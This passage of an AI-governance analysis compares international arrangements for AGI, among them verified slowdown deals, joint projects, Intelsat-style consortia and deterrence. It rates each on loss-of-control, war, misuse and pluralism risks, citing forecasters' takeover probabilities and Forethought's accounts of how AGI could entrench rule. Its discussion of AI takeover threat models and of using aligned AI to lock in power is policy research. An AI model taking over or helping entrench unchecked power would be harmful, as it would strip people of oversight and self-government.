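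Failure is worse if a cheater can make a lot of progress before anyone notices. If failure carried a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, the deal would be worth trying only if its chance of failing were below one in seven. If inspectors could always expose a cheater in time for the others to respond, failure might be no worse than racing, and the deal would be worth trying however likely it was to fail.

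The Plan A team's estimates of the danger from hidden projects ranged from about 10 to 20 per cent. Used as the chance of failure in the example, these give the deal a total risk of 6.5 to 8 per cent, which is lower than the risk from racing. But one author also thinks there is about an even chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the chance of secret cheating is 15 per cent, the chance of an open breakdown is 50 per cent, and the deal otherwise holds, then it is safer than racing only when the race that follows a breakdown carries a risk below 10.5 per cent. Several years of safety research would make that race safer than today's, but a large stock of new chips would make it more dangerous.

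The chance of failure can also grow while everyone is complying. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, each keeps adding chips during the pause, so the time the follower would need to reach the frozen frontier in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. As that time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If the cost doubles, the agreement never works.

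These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so they are not forecasts. They are still a warning for Plan A, which calls for a five-year pause, and they support Davidson's suggestion to freeze the supply of chips. A clear lead may also make a deal easier to enforce, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. However, Gan assumes that the leader's opportunity to cheat stays the same during the pause. If it grew with the leader's stock of chips, the agreement would fail sooner.

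### What forecasters expect

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, has made the most direct comparison of strategies in a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans". He estimated what would happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. The table gives his median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them. The third column is the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over.

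| Plan | What the United States does | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the time gained on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
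| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

The cautious version of the entente falls somewhere between Plans C and C+. Lifland expects it to be much safer than an all-out race but much more dangerous than a verified agreement. Plan C takes only about a month longer than Plan D but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 25 to 40 per cent, so most of that gain must come from greater effort on safety rather than from the delay. Sabotage gives at least six months more than domestic regulation but adds only 5 percentage points to that chance.

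Lifland expects safety work to get one million researcher-years under Plan A and 200 under Plan D, with about 200,000 times as much compute under Plan A.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors disagree widely about racing. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, and Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55 per cent. The authors' estimates for Plan A, the deal, run only from 70 to 81 per cent, so the lowest is still above the highest estimate for Plan D. Their agreement is some evidence for Plan A, but they designed it and share many assumptions about how fast AI will improve. They put the chance that governments adopt Plan A at 3 to 15 per cent, and the chance of Plan D at 25 to 50 per cent.

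Lifland's table does not include shared ownership or a project run jointly with China, and he gives no figures for an indefinite halt, although the AI Futures Project team thinks a halt might be better than Plan A. In its suggestions for further research, the team's *Plan A* lists both a halt and a "CERN for AI" as possible competitors, and says that nobody has published a scenario for any rival plan in nearly as much depth. A plan that exists only in outline can look better than Plan A because nobody has looked for its problems.

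Other evidence is of little help in judging which arrangement is safest. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online map of possible futures with AI, includes researchers' estimates of the odds of catastrophe. These estimates help show how dangerous the present course is, but not which arrangement would improve it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act out possible futures for advanced AI. The people who ran the game came away more aware of how uncertain the outcome is, and alternated between optimism and pessimism about it. No published survey or exercise appears to have compared all of these arrangements under the same conditions.

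### War

Models of an AI race usually leave out the possibility that a losing country attacks. *AI 2040* describes the danger of a third world war as unacceptably high under Plan D, because China, Russia and others would eventually realise that the United States was about to pull far ahead. It also treats war as a serious danger under Plan B, in which both sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage.

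An arrangement lowers this risk if it gives the weaker power a reason to wait. A joint project does so most directly, because China would share control of whatever the project built. A verified agreement gives each side evidence that the other is not about to break away. Intelsat for AGI does much less, because it offers China a minority share in a project that its rival controls. A Chinese government that feared American dominance would have nearly as much reason to attack the consortium's data centres as purely American ones, and some of the consortium's would be in allied countries. Open global investment would let China own shares, but Bostrom himself doubts that these would persuade a rival to give up its own project.

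MAIM lowers the risk of losing control by raising the risk of war, so its supporters have to compare the two. Delaney's guesses implied a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. If a third of such confrontations led to nuclear war, the risk of nuclear war would be nearly 6 per cent. If MAIM caused all of this danger and racing carried a 10 per cent risk of losing control, as in the earlier example, MAIM would have to remove more than half of that 10 per cent risk to be worthwhile. But some of the danger would exist without MAIM, because a frightened government might attack anyway. People who care most about the long-run future might also accept a higher risk of war, since the survivors of a nuclear war could perhaps rebuild, while humanity might never recover from losing control of superintelligence.

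### Misuse

The risk of misuse depends mostly on how many organisations hold dangerous models and how well they protect them. Suppose that each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its model weights to thieves. The chance of at least one theft in a year would then be 1 per cent with a single project and 21 per cent with 24 companies. A single project would attract more thieves, but the companies would be safer only if the project's chance of a theft were more than about 20 times that of each company.

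Lowering the risk of catastrophe favours a joint project or Intelsat for AGI. Forethought expects a monopoly to make model weights easier to secure and to let the project ban especially dangerous uses. Plan A does worse because it helps dozens of companies reach the frontier, so there are many more places to steal weights from. It does keep the companies' weights secret and provide an enormous budget for defence against biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

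Openness can slow a race between laboratories and also make dangerous models easier to build. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, if each publishes its discoveries immediately, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. But real laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Published research would also help a well-funded group train a dangerous model of its own, even if the weights stayed secret, as they would under Plan A.

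None of these arrangements can recall the open models that people have already downloaded. Small groups also don't need the best model in the world to do harm, so a treaty about superintelligence could succeed while misuse of weaker models got worse. Governments would have to deal with that misuse separately, by restricting the release of dangerous models and improving their defences against epidemics and cyberattacks.

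A joint project would probably lower the total risk most if it worked, but it is among the hardest to set up. A verified agreement comes next and has more research behind it. No arrangement is best on all three counts under every condition, so the table gives the condition each judgement depends on.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente | Lower if binding rules make the leaders spend their lead on safety | Higher unless rivals believe the coalition will leave their governments in place | Lower if members restrict the release of dangerous models |
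| Joint project with China | Much lower if no member has a secret project | Much lower while both superpowers stay in | Much lower if its security holds |
| Intelsat for AGI | Lower if its owners use their monopoly to slow down | Higher unless China accepts a minority share | Much lower if outsiders stop frontier training |
| Open global investment | Little change unless shareholders own all the competitors and can restrain them | Slightly lower if rival governments value their shares | Little change unless the host government regulates releases |
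| Bridge-power project | Higher if it joins the race, lower if it merges into a larger project | Little change unless a superpower sees it as a threat | Higher if it publishes its weights |
| Mutual deterrence | Lower if the threats slow every side, including the attacker | Higher unless governments can recognise a dangerous project reliably | Little change without separate controls on chips and weights |
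| Verified agreement | Much lower if secret cheating is unlikely and the extra time improves safety | Lower while inspections continue, higher if the deal collapses suddenly | Lower if the rules also cover weights and weaker models |

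## Which arrangement best preserves pluralism?

An AGI project that avoided every catastrophe might still end up governing everyone. Developing AGI in one place makes dangerous models easier to guard, but it also leaves fewer people able to refuse whoever is in charge. An arrangement can keep states independent without protecting the people inside them, or protect both for a generation and then let someone permanently determine the future.

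### From AGI project to world government

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that the first AGI project might become a de facto world government if four things are true:

1. Developers can align AGI, so that it follows the constitution they give it.
2. The project's governing board has the final say over that constitution, and so over the AGI and its successors.
3. A large intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
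4. Nobody stops the project before it has a decisive advantage.

Such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It could give power back by publishing its model weights or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

The argument could fail in several ways. If alignment fails, the project's board will not control the AI. If the need to build factories and run experiments slows AI progress, competitors will catch up. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold chip-making equipment, until the project shared its weights. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but does not claim to know how fast or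 concentrated it would be. The acceleration that Amodei reported in September 2026 is some evidence that it would be fast, while the short gap between the best closed and open models is evidence that it would not be concentrated.

A coalition would be harder to stop than a single country because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain, leaving outsiders with less leverage. It is therefore more likely than the United States alone to become a world government, though that government is less likely to be a dictatorship. This makes a coalition the better choice for people who mainly fear a single ruler, but not for those who fear any world government.

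### Why democracies, and why several of them

Forethought thinks that the prospect of a world government strengthens the case for putting several democratic governments in charge. It prefers governments to companies because corporate boards weren't designed to exercise political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore them all once the company had AGI. One reader of MacAskill and rosehadshar replied that democracies are untested too, since no elected official has ever had the chance to seize so much power so quickly. The reply is fair, and it makes the coalition's design more important than its members' past record.

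Forethought expects democracies to allow more moral reflection, compromise and trade than autocracies would. People who argue in public have to answer objections that a dictator can avoid hearing. Trade here includes moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less than what they get in return. For example, someone who hates litter could agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stopped littering.

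MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition should resist dictatorship better than one democracy. Each government fears that the others will disempower it, so it will insist on checks and balances. Also, few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so although a single leader might, the median leader of a coalition probably doesn't.

### When one partner holds most of the power

MacAskill and rosehadshar illustrate how much safer a joint project might become as more countries join. They suppose that a democracy's leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses at any given time. If n leaders would all have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that they all have such impulses is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four countries.

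This depends on how many leaders really have to cooperate. The table applies the same 20 per cent to several voting rules, assuming that the leaders' inclinations are independent of one another.

| Voting rule | Who must support an autocratic step | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One country runs the project | Its leader | 20% |
| Nine countries have equal votes | Any five leaders | 2% |
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary decision | The American president | 20% |
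| Intelsat for AGI, major decision | The American president and at least five other founders' leaders | 0.2% or less |

The American president holds 52 per cent of the votes and so is always the median voter. This means the rarity of would-be autocrats gives the coalition no extra protection on ordinary decisions. It gives a great deal of protection on major decisions, but only if the treaty keeps the rule that six founders must agree to them.

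The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a war or an economic crisis can strengthen authoritarian politics in many democracies at once. Suppose that each leader has a 65 per cent chance of authoritarian ambitions in one year out of ten, and a 15 per cent chance in other years. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four leaders have such ambitions rises from 0.16 to 1.8 per cent.

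Fear of disempowerment is a stronger protection when partners are roughly equal. In a lopsided coalition, the members with the most to fear are the least able to resist. They may win good terms when they sign the treaty but later find it safer to please the strongest member than to oppose it. In the fifth century BC, democratic Athens led an alliance of Greek cities against Persia. Many cities paid Athens money instead of supplying ships, so they had little to resist with when Athens turned the alliance into an empire.

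MacAskill's two reasons therefore support a coalition whose members have their own chips, data centres and usable model weights. As steps in this direction, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that America's democratic allies could build more data centres, and that Germany and Japan could make the most advanced chips as well as older ones. This would give them more bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, when chips would be scarce and new factories slow to build. Forethought acknowledges that it could also add to an international arms race.

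### The people outside the coalition

Even an evenly balanced coalition of democracies would exclude most of humanity. Forethought argues that excluding them reduces moral diversity less than it seems to. Going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

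That way of counting makes sense if each extra person is likely to repeat a view that somebody in the group already holds. But the people outside MacAskill's nine founding countries are not a random sample. The world has about 2 billion Muslims and more than a billion Hindus, and very few of them live in those countries. Including everyone would add only one factor of ten, but it would bring in whole traditions whose followers now have almost no say.

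A wider coalition could also be safer. Another reader wanted global governance to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible, especially failures with a common cause. Nine rich allies that depend on the same American companies might all fail together. India or Brazil might not fail with them, so adding one of them could protect the coalition more than adding another close American ally.

Forethought has two objections to a global democracy. The United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and demanding that it do so could lead it to build AGI alone. Voting by population would also be unsafe after AGI, because a country could create millions of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. Forethought therefore wants to fix each country's share of the votes. It admits that fixed shares could become badly disproportionate as populations change. They would start that way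 under MacAskill's plan, which would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes with 4.2 per cent of the world's people.

The need to fix voting shares doesn't justify any particular allocation. A treaty could give India and Brazil fixed shares too, and require their consent to the decisions that affect outsiders most.

### The people inside each state

Including an autocracy gives its government a say but may do nothing for its people. A joint project would protect the independence of both the United States and China, but the Chinese government might use the resulting AI to make its rule permanent.

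Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a government could use AI to entrench its rule. The government would train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it authority over the AI systems in the police and army. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and regularly consult the original to check that later versions had not drifted from their purpose. Past dictators have all died, but a future one might live indefinitely or leave behind an AI that imitated them. In the essay's example, Stalin fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime would also not need surveillance if it designed most of its citizens to approve of it.

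Intelsat for AGI would not prevent this. A country's good standing would not depend on how its government treats its own people, so a dictatorship could still receive the benefits. Keeping autocracies out does not free their citizens either. A project could require members to use AI that refuses to help with persecution, but governments that persecute their people are the least likely to accept such a rule.

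Deterrence has the same weakness, since it preserves several powers, good and bad, but guarantees their citizens nothing. States too weak to sabotage a superpower's data centres also gain little from it. Having several powers can still help ideas flourish. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* observes that China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of great philosophical variety, was also the age of the Warring States. It concludes that the absence of empire is good for a diversity of values but does not guarantee it. The example also shows that such diversity can come with relentless war.

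Citizens of democracies could lose power without a coup. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described a future United States in which nobody has a job and candidates compete to offer the best handouts. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Her interviewer, Qureshi, says Hadshar hopes that giving several branches of government the best AI systems would help prevent this. That remedy could be used under any of the arrangements, though none requires it.

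Open global investment might produce something similar worldwide, because dividends would make people richer without giving them a say in decisions. If an AGI company did become a world government, Forethought expects power to lie with its largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Wealth would still give people something to bargain with, but only as long as whoever holds political authority respects their property.

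### One group's values or many

Some people would accept concentrated power if the right people held it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, starts from the view that only a small range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On this view, even a rich and healthy civilisation could miss nearly all of that value, for instance by mistreating digital minds. If this is right, one might conclude that the group with the best values should try to take power.

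Forethought disagrees with a surprising number of the essay's early readers, who thought that even a dictator would probably hit the target. They expected that a dictator with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time would work out what was truly good and want to do it. But if there is an objective moral truth, people may find it so strange that they refuse to act on it. If there isn't, people who start with different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Many might not even want such advice, since politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook.

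Forethought puts more hope in a world where some people find the right values and can trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want a comfortable, fairly conventional utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such arguments helped persuade MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's value. He once thought the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value, and now says 5 to 10 per cent.

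A hypothetical example shows when bargaining is better than letting one group take control. Suppose ten groups are equally powerful, but only one has the right values and nobody knows which. If a randomly chosen group takes everything, there is a one-in-ten chance of an excellent future, and otherwise the future is worth almost nothing. Counting an excellent future as 1, the expected value is 0.1. If the groups keep equal shares and never trade, the right group uses a tenth of the resources well, so the value is again 0.1. Sharing is better on average only if the groups gain from trade. If trade let the right group achieve 60 per cent of what it wanted, the value would be 0.6.

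Trade helps most when groups want different things or would be satisfied with a small share, and it helps little when each group wants as much as possible of one very specific thing. For example, people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Threats can destroy the benefit of bargaining. One group might threaten to mistreat animals to extort resources from another group that cares about them. In the invented example, suppose groups use 5 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does ten times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The loss is 0.5, which brings the value of bargaining back down to 0.1. Keeping many groups able to bargain is therefore better only if some institution can enforce agreements and prevent extortion.

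A democratic majority could also prevent useful trades by banning something it barely cares about but a minority values highly. To get the benefits of trade, a coalition would have to protect minorities even when it could outvote them.

Forethought uses the narrow target to argue against seeking power for one's own values. In its example, a person with a billionth of the world's power would still have only a ten-millionth after a hundredfold increase, so they would probably do more good by improving everyone's chances of a good future. This reasoning does not carry over to a superpower, because a government with a quarter of the world's power would need only a fourfold increase to have all of it. Such a government's best reasons for restraint are that its values may be wrong and that the people who ended up running its project may not share them.

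Another reason to share is to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. Forethought points out that a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The average share is the same, but most people would gain less from the last fifth than they would lose by ending up with nothing. A leader who cared only about getting as much as possible for one cause would be indifferent between the two.

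In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that keeping the future open is less neutral than it sounds. MacAskill wanted civilisation to have enough central power to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson's point is strong, because an institution able to stop change might not let it resume. But a world without such an institution would have no protection against threats, or against one group outgrowing the rest. The practical question is whether people can create that power for a limited time and then take it away.

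### A convention to govern the intelligence explosion

MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (January 2026) proposes a way to postpone the biggest decisions. As Forethought describes it, a panel of experts would announce when the intelligence explosion had begun, using benchmarks for AI ability, investment and the wider economy. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights.

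The delegates would draft treaties on limits to further AI development, the ownership of resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers. They could extend the pause if a month was too short, or postpone particular decisions, such as who may claim other star systems.

The timing is difficult because the panel would have to act before one country was so far ahead that nobody else's threats mattered, but late enough for leaders to take the danger seriously and for AI to help them deliberate. One reader worried that the panel might announce an explosion that wasn't happening, or that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for a signal that never came. No such panel existed to judge the acceleration that Amodei reported.

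MacAskill expects that the United States would still be "calling the shots", so the other delegates could express their views but would have little control. He accepts that an agreement might mean little if the United States soon held all the power, and suggests that the convention could require further AI development to be a joint project. He also thinks a country with a lead of more than a month could pause for a month and stay ahead. Judging by released models, the United States could stay ahead through one such pause but not through many extensions.

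The founding of the United Nations suggests that a convention's outcome would depend heavily on work done beforehand. The San Francisco conference of 1945 lasted two months, but American officials had begun planning in 1939, and one of their committees met 45 times in nine months. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the United States and Britain did most of the work, nearly all of it before the conference. Campaign groups at San Francisco helped to get human rights and education into the Charter but had no influence on the veto. A one-month convention would probably approve existing drafts, so countries that wanted a real say would need to start writing years earlier.

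### Whether temporary arrangements stay temporary

Intelsat did replace its interim terms with new ones that reduced the American share of the vote. The UN Charter is a less encouraging precedent. Smaller countries disliked giving five states a permanent veto, and according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Momentum finally to change the UN Charter*, they accepted it on condition that a conference would review the Charter within ten years.

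That conference has never met. Sharei (2026), in *Reviving Article 109*, explains that the General Assembly voted in 1955 to hold one "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose a date. The Assembly kept renewing the committee until 1967, when it stopped asking it for reports. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, was still urging diplomats to prepare for the review in November.

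The five permanent members cannot veto the conference, but each can block any amendment the conference recommends. They do sometimes give way. In 1963 four of the five declined to support a larger Security Council, but all five ratified the change within 20 months. Sharei takes this as evidence that political pressure can work. It is weaker evidence that a powerful state will give up control, because the five added seats for others and kept their vetoes.

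Unlike the American lead in satellites, a lead in AGI might grow throughout the interim period. Forethought calls the danger "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. If its chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance that it ever loses power is only about 19 per cent.

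MacAskill's draft treaty sets a deadline for lasting terms but gives no rule for what happens if the members cannot agree. The United States could therefore keep the interim terms by blocking every alternative.

Forethought proposes a stronger kind of deadline, under which new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Forethought suggests the deadline could depend on how much computing has taken place, because a few calendar years might contain decades of change. But if an AGI project's rules lapsed, the host country might control the most powerful AI without any rules. A safer clause would replace the old terms with ones the leading country liked less, such as a smaller share of the votes, so that it had a reason to negotiate before the deadline.

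A leader with a decisive advantage could still ignore the clause. Members might reduce this risk by training the AGI to stop obeying the interim board on a set date. The same technique that could make a constitution permanent would make its expiry credible, if all the members could check the training and nobody could later undo it.

A verified agreement does best across the three kinds of pluralism, because several countries keep their own AI developers and nobody has to choose a permanent world order right away. But like the other arrangements, it does little to protect people from their own governments.

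| Arrangement | Among states | Within states | Over the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente | Weak for everyone outside the leading bloc | Good for members that stay democratic, little help to others | Weak unless the coalition gives up some of its lead |
| Joint project with China | Good for the two superpowers, uncertain for others | Weak, since each government could use the AI against its own people | Mixed, since rival values have a say but one institution could fix the outcome |
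| Intelsat for AGI | Moderate for the founders if their veto works, weak for others | Moderate for members, weak for people in autocracies | Moderate if the interim terms really end |
| Open global investment | Weak, since the host government keeps authority | Weak, since wealth spreads further than control | Moderate if many groups keep property they can trade |
| Bridge-power project | Good if it becomes an independent third power | Depends on each member's own laws | Moderate if it remains independent |
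| Mutual deterrence | Good for states strong enough to threaten sabotage | No protection | Mixed, since several powers survive but so may their regimes |
| Verified agreement | Good while inspections work | Mixed, since published research informs citizens but monitoring could help rulers control them | Good if people use the time to reflect and the controls can end |
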